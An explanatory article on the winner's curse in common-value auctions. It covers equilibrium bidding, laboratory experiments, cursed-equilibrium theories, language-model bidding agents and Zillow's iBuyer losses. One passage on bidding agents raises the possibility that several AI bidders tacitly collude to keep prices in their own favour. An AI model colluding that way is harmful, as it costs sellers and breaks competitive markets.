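# Overbidding, the winner's curse and collusion when language models bid in auctions

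## What is the winner's curse, and when is a bid too high?

An auction sets a price by collecting bids from rival buyers or rival sellers. The winner's curse is a loss that can come from winning one. It arises when an item is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows how much, so the bidder who overestimates its worth the most tends to bid highest, win and pay too much. The idea comes from three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who in 1971 blamed it for oil companies' poor returns on offshore drilling leases, as Kagel and Levin recount in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001).

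Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now bid in auctions, and developers are building them to buy advertising, supplies and goods. Such a bidder can lose its owner money by overpaying. Several of them can also harm the other side of the market by jointly keeping bids down or prices up. Recognising either problem requires knowing what a sound bid would have been, which depends on the auction's rules and on what the bidders know.

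### Auction formats

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Governments sell mineral rights on public land this way. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Most auctions of stamps by mail follow this rule, according to *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004). If three collectors bid 50, 70 and 90 for a stamp, the one who bid 90 wins under both rules, but pays 90 in a first-price auction and 70 in a second-price auction.

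In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps and bidders drop out until one is left. That bidder pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Art and antiques auctions are a looser version, in which people may call out their own prices.

In a reverse auction, suppliers bid for a contract and the lowest price wins. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written for the Nobel prize that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson won for auction theory, gives the example of household refuse collection, where the company that empties the bins has often underbid its competitors. The theory is the same as for ordinary auctions, except that a supplier has a cost where a buyer has a value, and its mistake is to bid too low instead of too high.

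### Private and common values

An item has a private value when each bidder knows what it is worth to them, and nothing the other bidders know would change that value. The Academy's example is a charity auction of a dinner with a celebrity. Someone who would pay 500 has no reason to revise that figure on hearing that another bidder would pay only 100.

An item has a common value when it is worth the same to every bidder but none knows that worth for certain when bidding. Dealers bidding for a raw diamond, for example, all care about what the cut stones will fetch, but each has only an estimate, which economists call a signal. Klemperer distinguishes the two cases by whether learning a rival's signal would change a bidder's own estimate, as it would with a common value.

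Most real auctions combine common and private values. When companies bid for a gas field, the size of the reservoir is the same for all of them, but each has its own extraction costs. It still makes sense to start with the pure cases, because theory gives exact bids for them.

### Equilibrium bids when bidders know their values

With an equilibrium bid, no bidder can gain by bidding differently while all the others follow the equilibrium rule. The standard calculations assume that bidders care only about their average profit, not about risk.

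Take a first-price auction for an item worth 80 to one of the bidders. A bid of 80 can never earn that bidder anything. A lower bid leaves a profit but wins less often, and the best bid balances the two. Suppose that all values between zero and some maximum are equally likely, that each bidder's value is independent of the others', and that each of the n − 1 rivals bids a fixed fraction of its value. The chance that a bid b beats any one rival is then proportional to b, and the chance that it beats all of them is proportional to b raised to the power n − 1. With a value of v, expected profit is proportional to

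(v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹

and this is greatest at b = (n − 1)/n × v. If everybody bids that fraction, nobody can do better by changing. The bidder with a value of 80 should therefore bid 40 against one rival, 60 against three and 70 against seven.

Bid shading means deliberately bidding below one's value or estimate. With private values, bidders shade only to keep some profit, and they shade less as competition increases.

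In a second-price auction, the equilibrium bid is the bidder's own value. Klemperer proves this by cases. Suppose the value is 80 and the bidder offers 90. The extra 10 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90. If that bid is 85, the bidder wins and pays 85 for something worth 80. If the bidder instead offers 70, the outcome changes only if the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. So bidding anything other than 80 never helps, whatever the rivals do. The same reasoning applies to the clock auction with private values, where a bidder should stay in until the price reaches its value and then leave.

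*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses these rules to score language models' bids. It measures each bid's distance from (n − 1)/n times value in first-price auctions and from value itself in second-price auctions.

### Deriving the winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same amount to every bidder. In Kagel and Levin's experimental design, that value is V, and each of n bidders receives a private signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere from V − e to V + e. The bidders know e. Taken alone, each signal is as likely to be too high as too low.

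The highest signal is another matter. Scatter n points at random along a line of length 2e, and on average they cut it into n + 1 equal gaps. The top point therefore lies one gap, or 2e/(n + 1), below the upper end of the line. Since the upper end is V + e, the highest signal is on average

V + e − 2e/(n + 1) = V + e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The second term on the right is the average overestimate in the winner's signal when the bidder with the highest signal wins. It grows with the number of bidders.

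If e = 12, the highest signal overestimates the value by an average of 12 × 3/5 = 7.2 with four bidders and 12 × 6/8 = 9.0 with seven. If the true value is 100, four bidders will on average hold signals of 92.8, 97.6, 102.4 and 107.2. If they all bid their signals in a first-price auction, the bidder at 107.2 wins and loses 7.2. The loss comes entirely from selection, because every bidder reads their signal correctly and makes an unbiased estimate, but the auction picks the bidder with the largest overestimate.

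A bidder does not see V, so it has to run the argument backwards. Before the auction, its best guess of the value is its own signal, x. Given that x is the highest of the n signals, the expected value falls to

x − e(n − 1)/(n + 1),

or x − 7.2 with four bidders. A sensible bidder deducts this amount before bidding, as if it had already heard that it won. The deduction costs nothing when it turns out to be wrong, since a bidder whose signal is not the highest does not win in equilibrium anyway.

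The deduction alone only brings the average profit up to zero. Kagel and Levin point out that a bidder who expects no profit from winning risks nothing by bidding lower, since it forgoes a worthless win if it now loses and makes money if it still wins. All bidders reason this way, and in equilibrium they deduct about e in total. To see why they stop there, suppose every bidder bids its signal minus e. A bidder's margin if it wins, meaning V minus its bid, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2e, and the larger the margin, the smaller the chance of winning. Changing its bid by 1 in either direction makes the bidder worse off. Raising the bid replaces the margins just under 2e, at which it hardly ever wins, with margins below zero, at which it always wins and loses money. Lowering the bid replaces the margins between 0 and 1, at which it wins fairly often, with margins above 2e,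 at which it never wins.

The winner's average profit is then 2e/(n + 1), which is e minus the overestimate. When e = 12, this profit is 4.8 with four bidders and 3.0 with seven.

With four bidders, 7.2 of the total deduction of 12 corrects for the winner's curse and the other 4.8 is for profit. With seven bidders, the split is 9.0 and 3.0. More competition increases the correction and reduces the profit. In this design the two effects cancel, so the right bid barely changes with the number of rivals, although the loss from bidding one's signal rises from 7.2 to 9.0. More uncertainty calls for more shading, and doubling e doubles it. This agrees with Wilson's finding, as summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, that bidders grow more cautious and prices fall as the value becomes harder to estimate.

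All this holds away from the ends of the range of possible values. Suppose bidders know that the value lies between 50 and 250, with e = 12 as before. A bidder with a signal of 55 can rule out everything below 50, so the simple correction no longer applies to it. The formulas hold for signals at least e inside both ends, here from 62 to 238. Within that stretch the exact equilibrium bid in a first-price auction is x − e + h(x), where

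h(x) = 2e/(n + 1) × exp[−(n/2e) × (x − L − e)]

and L is the lowest possible value. The extra term h(x) dies away fast. With four bidders it adds 4.8 to the bid at a signal of 62, about 0.65 at 74, and less than 0.01 at 100.

Some experiments have no such middle range. Shah and colleagues draw the common value from 20 to 29 and add noise of up to 20 in either direction, so a bidder with a signal of 45 can work out that the item is worth between 25 and 29. The logic of selection still applies to such designs, but the arithmetic for e = 12 does not.

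The loss from the same mistake depends on the auction format. If everyone bids their own signal in a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest signal, which is 102.4 in the example with four bidders, and loses 2.4. In equilibrium, a bidder in this format bids what the item would be worth if the bidder's own signal were tied for highest. This means deducting e(n − 2)/n from the signal, which is 6.0 with four bidders and about 8.6 with seven.

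In an open clock auction, bidders also learn from one another. The bidder with the lowest signal should leave when the price reaches that signal. The others can infer the signal from the exit, and each then stays until the price reaches the midpoint between the lowest signal and its own. In the example, the bidder with a signal of 102.4 leaves at 97.6, and the winner pays that price and earns 2.4. This is half the profit of the first-price equilibrium, because the shared information gives bidders less reason to be cautious, and the difference goes to the seller.

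| Winner's average profit when e = 12 | Four bidders | Seven bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, all bid their own signals | −7.2 | −9.0 |
| First-price, equilibrium bids | +4.8 | +3.0 |
| Second-price, all bid their own signals | −2.4 | −6.0 |
| Second-price, equilibrium bids | +3.6 | +2.6 |
| Ascending clock, equilibrium bids | +2.4 | +1.5 |

The winner's curse also occurs in reverse auctions, where the lowest bid wins. If four builders each estimate the cost of a job to within 12 either way, the lowest estimate is on average 7.2 too low, and a builder who wins by quoting it will lose that much on average.

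### Three meanings of overbidding

Researchers say that a bidder overbids when its bid exceeds some benchmark, and they do not all use the same one.

In the mildest sense, a bid is too high if it exceeds the equilibrium bid. In a first-price auction with four bidders and private values, someone with a value of 80 who bids 70 has overbid, since the equilibrium bid is 60. The bidder still earns 10 on winning, so it hasn't paid more than the item is worth, but it would earn more on average by bidding 60 if the others follow the equilibrium rule. Bidders can also overbid and still profit when the item has a common value. If four bidders each deduct 9 from their signals where equilibrium calls for 12, the winner earns 1.8 on average instead of 4.8.

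Bidding above one's own value is a simpler error than the winner's curse because it doesn't involve hidden information. A bidder can be faulted for it only if they know the value. In a first-price auction, such a bid loses money whenever it wins. In a second-price auction, it often does no harm because the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers 90 for an item worth 80 can do so many times without a loss, until the highest rival bid falls between 80 and 90.

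The winner's curse concerns a third benchmark, the expected value of the item given that the bidder wins. With four bidders and e = 12, this benchmark is 7.2 below the signal. A bidder who deducts 5 is bidding below its own estimate, but still loses 2.2 on average when its signal is the highest and it wins. Only a bid above this benchmark shows the error behind the curse, which is treating an estimate as equally good whether one wins or loses. Inexperienced people regularly make this error in laboratory auctions, and Shah and colleagues found that language models do too.

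Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, argued that Kagel and Levin had greatly overstated how much of the curse their early data contained. But they accepted that, for bidders with private signals, the right test is the bid minus the expected value given the highest signal. Because this test concerns averages, one bad purchase is poor evidence of the curse. With four bidders, someone who deducts 8 from their signal will lose money on any item they win whose true value is more than 8 below that signal, but will still gain an average of 0.8 per win.

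The test also depends on the bidder with the highest signal winning, which may not happen when some bidders bid erratically. Kagel and Levin answer that even if bids are unrelated to signals, a bid above the line loses money on average when all the rivals also bid above it.

The term "winner's curse" has two meanings. Many theorists use it for the gap between the signal and the expected value given a win, which is 7.2 here, so they apply it even to bidders who allow for the gap perfectly and lose nothing. Experimenters generally use it for the loss that comes from ignoring the gap.

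### Tacit collusion and bidding agents

Bids can also be too low for the seller. In tacit collusion, rival bidders keep prices in their own favour through repeated play, without any agreement. Each holds back because it expects that bidding aggressively now would lead the others to bid aggressively later. The resulting prices are supracompetitive, meaning they favour the colluding bidders more than the equilibrium of a single auction would. A low bid alone is not a sign of collusion, since four bidders who each deduct 12 from their signals are bidding as competitively as theory predicts.

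At its simplest, a language-model bidding agent is a model that receives a written prompt and replies with a bid. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the prompt gives the model a role ("You are Bidder Andy"), names the other bidders, explains the rules, states the model's value or signal, and tells it to maximise its expected profit. The model must reply with a short plan and a number, each inside its own pair of tags. Ordinary software then compares the bids and determines the winner and the price. In repeated auctions, the prompt can also include the model's earlier values, wins and profits, and everyone's past bids. In a clock auction, the software prompts the model at each step to choose whether to stay in. For a common value, the prompt explains how the signal arises, gives the range of the noise, and states that the item is worth the same to everyone. It does not warn that a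 winning bidder's signal was probably too high, so the model has to infer this.

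## Why do people fall into the winner's curse?

Many economists doubted Capen, Clapp and Campbell's explanation for the poor returns on offshore leases, because it meant that large companies had repeated an expensive mistake for years. The claim could also have been self-serving, since rivals might bid less at the next sale if oil companies complained publicly of overpaying (Kagel, 2003).

Data from the lease sales could not show whether companies had fallen for the winner's curse. In 1987, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that early leases lost money on average when seven or more companies had bid. The winner's curse would explain this, since it gets worse with more bidders, but the three economists preferred another explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and overpaid only where more turned up.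 To test which explanation was right, researchers needed auctions in which they knew the true value and every bidder's information.

### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson ran the first laboratory test in 1983, with MBA students at Boston University. The students bid in first-price auctions for the value of four jars. One jar held 800 pennies, another 160 nickels, another 200 large paper clips priced at 4 cents each, and the last 400 small paper clips priced at 2 cents each. Each jar was worth $8, but the students had to estimate this by eye, and the closest guess won $2. There were 48 auctions, four in each of 12 classes, and the students learned no results until the end, according to Thaler (1988).

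The average guess was only $5.13, which should have protected the students from overpaying. Even so, the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Students who were less sure of their guesses bid only slightly less, by about 3 cents for each extra $1 in their range of plausible values.

This was weak evidence of a lasting error, because a few extremely high bids pulled up the average and the bidders had no chance to learn from a loss.

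### Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment

Kagel and Levin gave people that chance. Their auctions followed the common-value design described earlier, with private signals within e of the true value. The experimenters gave each bidder some starting cash, added profits and deducted losses, and anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop bidding. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, the signals behind them, the true value and the winner's profit. Bidders could rule out a loss by bidding their signal minus e. All the participants had already taken part in at least one series of such auctions.

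| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit | Equilibrium profit | Winning bids above the expected value given the highest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

People made a reasonable profit in small groups, though well below the equilibrium profit, and roughly broke even in large groups. Many of them took part in both. In one series, the average profit was $7.53 with four bidders and −$2.92 with five to seven, where theory predicted $6.51 and $3.64. People raised their bids when they faced more rivals, although bidders should correct more for the winner's curse as their number grows. They seem to have learned how much to shade their bids against three rivals without understanding why they needed to.

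Kagel and Levin also tested the effect of revealing information by announcing the lowest signal to everyone in some auctions. In theory this raises the seller's revenue. Without the announcement, each bidder bids as if its own signal were the highest, so the lowest signal is, on average, higher than most bidders expected. They raise their bids when they learn it, and the bidder with the highest signal must then bid more to stay ahead.

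The effect can reverse if bidders have ignored the winner's curse. In the earlier example, the four signals were 92.8, 97.6, 102.4 and 107.2. A bidder who holds 107.2 and learns that the lowest signal is 92.8 can work out that the item is probably worth about 100, halfway between the two. If that bidder had planned to bid close to 107.2, they now have a reason to bid less. In the experiment, the announcement raised revenue in small groups by 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, although it was predicted to raise revenue by $1.78.

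Cox and colleagues showed that these predictions rested on a mistake. The formula assumed that the person with the lowest signal would bid that signal and never win. But if everyone else follows the formula, that person can profit by bidding more, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium. Kagel later added the condition that the rules require that person to bid their signal. The error undermines the comparison with theory, but not the finding that revenue fell in large groups.

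Cox and colleagues also ran significance tests on the auctions without announcements and found little sign of a winner's curse in groups of either size. The average loss of $0.54 is too small to distinguish from zero. The 1986 data show more firmly that experienced people earned much less than they could have.

Beginners provide clearer evidence of losses. Kagel, Levin, Battalio and Meyer (1989) ran 11 series of auctions with people new to the task. Over the first nine auctions, winners lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidders would have made $1.90. This time overbidding was widespread rather than confined to a few reckless people, as 59% of all bids and 82% of winning bids were above the item's expected value given the highest signal. About 41% of the participants went bankrupt. Later auctions produced small profits, partly because the worst overbidders had dropped out.

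Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that people could not lose more than their starting cash, so high bids might have been a sensible gamble with the experimenters' money. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly everyone had enough at stake. In their simulations with e = 30, a balance of $4.50 made it unprofitable to depart from the equilibrium bid, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. The objection also implies that people should bid more aggressively in small groups, but they did the opposite. Lind and Plott gave people a steady income from private-value auctions, which almost eliminated bankruptcies, and largely confirmed the original results.

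### Experience and open bidding

Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) compared sealed bids with an ascending clock auction. The beginners in the table had signals with e = 12, and the very experienced bidders had e = 18.

| Winner's average profit | First-price, actual | First-price, equilibrium | Clock, actual | Clock, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four beginners | −$1.32 | $5.01 | −$0.78 | $2.25 |
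| Seven beginners | −$3.75 | $2.76 | −$1.80 | $1.68 |
| Four very experienced bidders | $3.37 | $6.77 | $1.16 | $2.82 |
| Seven very experienced bidders | $0.76 | $3.86 | $1.01 | $1.01 |

Beginners lost money in both formats, but less in the clock auction. Theory predicts that the seller earns more from the clock auction, but among the groups in the table, that happened only with four very experienced bidders, who paid $2.21 more on average. Beginners overpaid so much with sealed bids that they paid less in the clock auction.

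People combined their own signal with the most recent exit price, and gave their own signal less weight as more rivals left. This is close to averaging all the signals seen so far, whereas the equilibrium rule uses only a bidder's own signal and the first exit price. The two methods produce similar prices, but a bidder can average signals without realising that winning is bad news about the item's value.

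Experience outside the laboratory may not help people bid better in laboratory auctions. Managers from construction firms did no better than students in a laboratory version of the kind of auction their firms bid in.

Feedback can even increase overbidding. Fu, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making*, ran second-price auctions of coin jars with 350 students in Beijing, half of them working in Mandarin, their native language, and half in English. Each student saw a sample of ten coins before bidding. In the first auction, 95% of winners overpaid in Mandarin and 68% in English. The researchers suggest that a foreign language weakens quick, intuitive judgements. After every auction, the students saw the two highest bids, and those working in English soon raised their own. Over the next nine auctions, about 85% of winners overpaid in both languages. A careful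 bidder among overbidders seldom wins, and may conclude that they should bid more.

### Cursed equilibrium

In 2005, Eyster and Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium as a formal account of the error. A cursed bidder predicts correctly how high its rivals will bid but ignores the link between their bids and their signals. It therefore doesn't recognize that winning is bad news about the item's value, since its rivals bid less because their signals were lower.

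In an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997), two people bid in a second-price auction for an item worth x + y. One sees only x and the other only y, and each number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 4. A cursed bidder who sees x assumes y is 2.5, its overall average, and bids x + 2.5.

The equilibrium bid is 2x. If the rival bids 2y, a bidder who wins pays 2y for something worth x + y, for a profit of x − y. This profit is positive only when y is below x, and a bid of 2x wins in exactly those cases.

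The two rules give the same bid when x is 2.5. A cursed bidder bids above equilibrium on lower signals and below it on higher ones. With a signal of 1.5, for example, the cursed bid is 4 and the equilibrium bid is 3. With a signal of 3.5, they are 6 and 7. If both people are cursed, the winner pays y + 2.5 and makes a profit of x − 2.5. The winner therefore loses money when both signals are below 2.5, which happens in a quarter of auctions. The average profit is 0.5, half the equilibrium profit.

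Avery and Kagel estimated that inexperienced people bid about 1.13x + 2.64. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that this is statistically indistinguishable from x + 2.5 but clearly different from the equilibrium bid of 2x. Experienced people bid about 1.34x + 1.99, which is slightly closer to equilibrium.

Eyster and Rabin allow for such intermediate cases with a number χ between 0 and 1. As Chen, Eden and Wang explain in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), a partly cursed bidder gives weight χ to the profit it would expect if rivals' bids had nothing to do with their signals, and weight 1 − χ to the true expected profit. In the two-bidder auction, its bid is

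χ(x + 2.5) + (1 − χ)2x.

The slope of the experienced bidders' line implies a χ of about 0.66 and its constant term implies about 0.80, so even they were mostly cursed.

### Accounts without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know how their rivals bid. People would normally learn this from experience, but the curse is strongest in those with no experience. Two other theories don't assume this knowledge.

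In level-k thinking, people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 bidder follows some simple rule, such as bidding at random. A level-1 bidder makes the best reply to level-0 bidders, a level-2 bidder makes the best reply to level-1 bidders, and so on. Crawford and Iriberri applied this idea to the winner's curse in 2007. A random bid contains no information about the item, so someone who mistakenly believes that rivals bid at random is right, given that belief, to ignore what winning implies.

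In Avery and Kagel's auction, a level-1 bidder who expects random bids also bids x + 2.5. A level-2 bidder expects the rival to bid y + 2.5, so it expects to earn x − 2.5 if it wins. When its signal is above 2.5, it should bid at least 6.5 to win every time, and when its signal is below 2.5, it should bid no more than 3.5 to lose every time. On average, a mixture of level-1 and level-2 bidders could look much like a group of partly cursed bidders, so we can't tell from the estimated lines which theory is right.

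Cohen and Li's 2026 theory, cursed rationalizability, keeps the cursed error but drops the assumption that people predict their rivals' bids correctly. It starts with every possible bid and repeatedly removes those that no cursed bidder would make, whatever they believed about which of the remaining bids their rivals will choose. Unlike level-k thinking, it needs no assumption about how a level-0 bidder behaves or how many people are at each level.

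In Avery and Kagel's auction, one round of eliminating bids leaves a cursed bidder with a single bid, x + 2.5. The bidder treats the item as having a private value of x + 2.5, and in a second-price auction the best bid is one's private value, whatever the rivals do. The only extra assumption is that the bidder thinks every rival bid is possible. Without the cursed error, the same procedure leaves every bid from x + 1 to x + 4, so the theory of fully rational bidders makes a much vaguer prediction unless one also assumes equilibrium.

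Avery and Kagel also tried a version in which one bidder received an extra 1 for winning. In equilibrium, that bidder should win every time. If both bidders are cursed, the bidder with the bonus should win about 78% of the time. In the experiment, that bidder won 62% to 71% of the time.

### Reasoning about events that have not happened

Another explanation is that people have trouble reasoning about hypothetical events of any kind. To avoid the curse, a bidder has to work out what winning would imply about the item's value before anyone has won. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models people as learning from events they observe but overlooking what they could infer from hypothetical ones.

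Their example is a bet between two people, with three equally likely outcomes. The first person gains 3, gains 1 or loses 3, and the second person gets the opposite result. The first person knows whether the third outcome has occurred, and accepts the bet only if it has not. The second person knows only that the outcome is the second or the third, and so could lose 1 or gain 3. If they must decide at the same time, accepting looks attractive to the second person because the average of those results is a gain of 1. But the bet takes place only if the first person accepts too, which rules out the third outcome and means the second person always loses 1.

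If the second person sees the first accept the bet, the mistake is easier to spot, because the acceptance rules out the third outcome. Cursed equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in both versions of the bet, whereas the sequential theory predicts the mistake only when the two people decide at the same time. The sequential theory can therefore explain why beginners lose less in clock auctions, where they watch rivals drop out.

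Several experiments help to separate the explanations. Holt and Sherman (1994) tested whether people overbid simply because they enjoy winning. In their game, a buyer makes one offer for a company worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer. The buyer doesn't know v, and a computer playing the owner accepts any offer of at least v. A buyer who falls into the winner's curse overlooks that the owner will sell only if v is no higher than the offer, and that higher offers therefore buy better companies on average. If v lies between 1.50 and 6.00, this mistake leads the buyer to offer 3.56 when the best offer is 3.00. If v lies between 0.50 and 1.00, the buyer offers 0.81 when the best offer is 1.00. People did offer too much in the first case and too little in the second, whereas a love of winning would have raised their offers in both.

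Charness and Levin (2009) removed the opponent. People bid for a company whose value was on a card that they turned over, and they still overbid. They had no rivals to misjudge, so level-k thinking cannot explain this result. In a simpler game with only two possible values, most of the overbidding disappeared when Charness and Levin presented the decision as a choice between lotteries and stated what would happen in each case.

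Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (2025) had each person bid against computer players that copied that person's own past bids. People still fell for the curse, which suggests that misjudging how others bid is not the only cause. Koch and Penczynski concluded that a good model of these auctions has to allow for both mistaken beliefs about rivals and the failure to consider what winning implies.

### When the uncertainty is a probability

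How an auction presents uncertainty also matters. In *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) ran first-price auctions in which groups of four people bid for lottery tickets. In some auctions the bidders knew the chance of a payout but not its size. In others, which the researchers call common-probability auctions, they knew the size but not the chance.

Suppose the known figure is 60 and the signal is 50. The ticket offers either a 60% chance of winning about 50 or about a 50% chance of winning 60. Based on the signal alone, both are worth about 30. With e = 8, the expected value given that this signal is the highest is 27.1 in both cases, and the equilibrium bid is about 25.2.

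People nevertheless bid much more when the size of the payout was uncertain than when the chance of winning it was. With an uncertain payout, their average bid was above the ticket's expected value given the signal alone, which is as much as a fully cursed bidder would offer. With an uncertain chance, the average bid was slightly below equilibrium. Winners lost an average of 24.04 credits when the payout was uncertain and 10.04 when the chance was, with 6 credits worth a dollar. The theories above do not predict this gap, because the two auctions are the same game described in different terms.

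The smaller losses do not prove that people reasoned better about probabilities, because their bids also followed their signals less closely. This made the winner less likely to hold the highest signal, so the curse was weaker to begin with. Ngangoué and Schotter also excluded people who often made bids that could not possibly pay off, 13 of the 52 in the common-probability auctions and 3 of the 55 in the others. The gap in bids remained when they included them.

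Further experiments traced the gap to competition. When people priced the same tickets without an auction, they valued both kinds at close to their expected payout. But people who had just taken part in 40 auctions overestimated the average payout of tickets with an uncertain prize, while their estimates for tickets with an uncertain chance stayed accurate. When asked to suppose that they held the highest signal, they should have lowered their estimates, but they gave almost the same ones as before.

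In a final experiment, Ngangoué and Schotter told bidders that they held the highest signal and what the ticket was worth on average in that case. This lowered bids for tickets with an uncertain prize, but many people still bid more than that average. They had also predicted, correctly, that their strongest rival would bid high.

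## Have automated buyers overpaid in real markets?

The American property website Zillow ran a program called Zillow Offers, which used algorithms to buy homes from their owners and resell them within months. In 2021 the part of its business built around the program lost $881 million before tax. Overpaying for homes caused only part of that loss, and investors and the company still disagree about why Zillow overpaid.

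Zillow and its competitors did not use language models to price these homes. Zillow's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes neural networks that estimate a home's price from past sales, tax assessments, public records and details such as floor area and location. But any automated buyer can have the same problem when it can only estimate an item's value and the seller knows more.

### How Zillow set its offers

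Zillow Offers was an iBuyer, a company that makes quick cash offers for homes online. An owner who accepts doesn't have to advertise the home or wait for a buyer. The iBuyer then lists the home for sale.

Zillow therefore had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold.

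Much of the public account of how Zillow turned its predictions into offers comes from a lawsuit by investors who say the company misled them, so the details here are allegations rather than court findings. A federal court in Washington state summarised the complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). According to that summary, Zillow at first combined an algorithm's price with the judgement of specialist pricing analysts. In February 2021 it began basing initial offers in some markets on the Zestimate, its public estimate of a home's value. This removed the pricing expert from the process, according to the same court's earlier ruling in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with its competitors, in which managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

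The Zestimate had a median error of 2.65% for homes already listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. The second figure is more relevant to iBuyers, because many people who sell to them never list their home. At the end of 2021 Zillow was selling homes for about $400,000 on average. At that price, half of the estimates for unlisted homes would be wrong by more than $29,000, while 2% of the price is $8,000. Zillow's final offers may have been more accurate than the Zestimate, since iBuyers also inspect homes briefly.

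### Why owners accept the offers that are too high

Owners know about noisy neighbours, bad smells and poor light, which an algorithm can easily miss. They can also ask an estate agent what their home would sell for. This helps them recognise and turn down low offers, so an iBuyer's underestimates don't cancel out its overestimates.

Suppose a home would sell for $400,000, and the iBuyer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $370,000 to $430,000. The iBuyer offers its estimate minus a fixed deduction. The owner knows what the home is worth and would give up $10,000 for a quick sale, so they accept any offer of at least $390,000.

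If the deduction is $10,000, offers range from $360,000 to $420,000. The owner accepts only offers in the upper half, which average $405,000. The iBuyer planned to pay $10,000 less than the home was worth, but on average it pays $5,000 more.

| Deduction from the estimate | Share of offers accepted | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | $405,000 |
| $20,000 | 33% | $400,000 |
| $30,000 | 17% | $395,000 |

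Ignoring the costs of holding and reselling the home, the buyer earns the most per offer by deducting $30,000. This is the largest possible error in the estimate, as was the equilibrium deduction in the common-value auction. With a larger deduction, the buyer would earn more on each purchase, but too few owners would accept the offer.

A careful iBuyer should therefore expect most owners to refuse. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, presented this as a drawback because the other 90% were disappointed. Even with so few acceptances, Zillow's offers may still have been too high, because if its estimates were poor, the owners who accepted could have been those with the most overpriced offers.

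An iBuyer can overpay even without rivals, because an owner's decision to accept suggests that the home is worth less than the iBuyer estimated. Economists call this adverse selection. It resembles the winner's curse, in which the evidence comes from rivals' lower signals. An iBuyer overbids if its offer exceeds the home's expected value given that the owner accepts. Holt and Sherman's game about buying a company has the same structure.

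If every bidder in a common-value auction deducts another $5,000, the same bidder still wins with the same overestimate. But when an iBuyer lowers its offers, the owners who still accept are those whose homes it has overestimated the most. In the example, raising the deduction from $10,000 to $30,000 increases the average overestimate on the homes it buys from $15,000 to $25,000. An iBuyer that noticed it was overpaying by $5,000 and cut its offers by $5,000 would therefore still overpay by $2,500.

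An iBuyer can face both problems at once if the owner collects offers from several companies and takes the highest, which is in effect a first-price auction.

### How iBuyers made money before 2021

iBuyers can avoid overpaying. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied home sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. The iBuyers there, which included Zillow, paid about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes in the same postcode and quarter. They resold homes for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. On a typical home this came to roughly $9,000 on the purchase and $4,000 on the sale, before staff, borrowing and other costs. They also charged owners a fee of around 7%, slightly more than an estate agent would.

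The premium on resale suggests that the iBuyers bought at a discount, and that the low purchase prices didn't just reflect faults missing from the data. Such faults should also have reduced the resale prices, especially as iBuyers seldom made major renovations.

iBuyers managed this partly by avoiding homes that are hard for an algorithm to value. Buchak and colleagues identified these homes by fitting a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and checking which kinds of home it priced badly, such as those on large plots. iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price. Among the homes they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on those that were harder to price.

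Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the market in which some homes need a repair that the owner knows about but the iBuyer might miss. The iBuyer receives an imperfect signal of the home's condition and chooses the offer p that maximises its expected profit. This is the sum, over each possible repair cost r, of

P(r given the signal) × P(owner accepts p, given r) × (V − p − r),

where V is what the home is worth to the iBuyer in good condition. The middle term captures adverse selection, because an owner facing a large repair bill is more willing to accept. A cursed buyer would use the same chance of acceptance whatever the repair cost, and would therefore expect to buy better homes than it gets.

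When the model is fitted to data from 2018, iBuyers account for about 5% of home sales. If they could not tell good homes from bad ones, their share would fall to just above 1%. They would have almost no customers if they took 90 days to complete a purchase, about as long as an ordinary sale, instead of the 15 days assumed in the standard version. In a slow market, iBuyers have to offer less, because an empty home costs money and a leaking roof may go unnoticed. The lower offers drive away the owners of good homes.

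A very fast market is also dangerous for an iBuyer. When ordinary sales take about 30 days, owners will give up little for a faster sale, so mainly those with faulty homes accept an iBuyer's offer. In the model, the iBuyers' share then falls close to zero, and about 80% of the homes they buy after a good signal need repairs.

In the earlier example, an iBuyer that deducts $20,000 breaks even when owners will give up $10,000 for a quick sale. If owners will give up only $2,000, they refuse anything below $398,000, and the average price the iBuyer pays rises to $404,000. It then loses money, even though its estimates are no worse.

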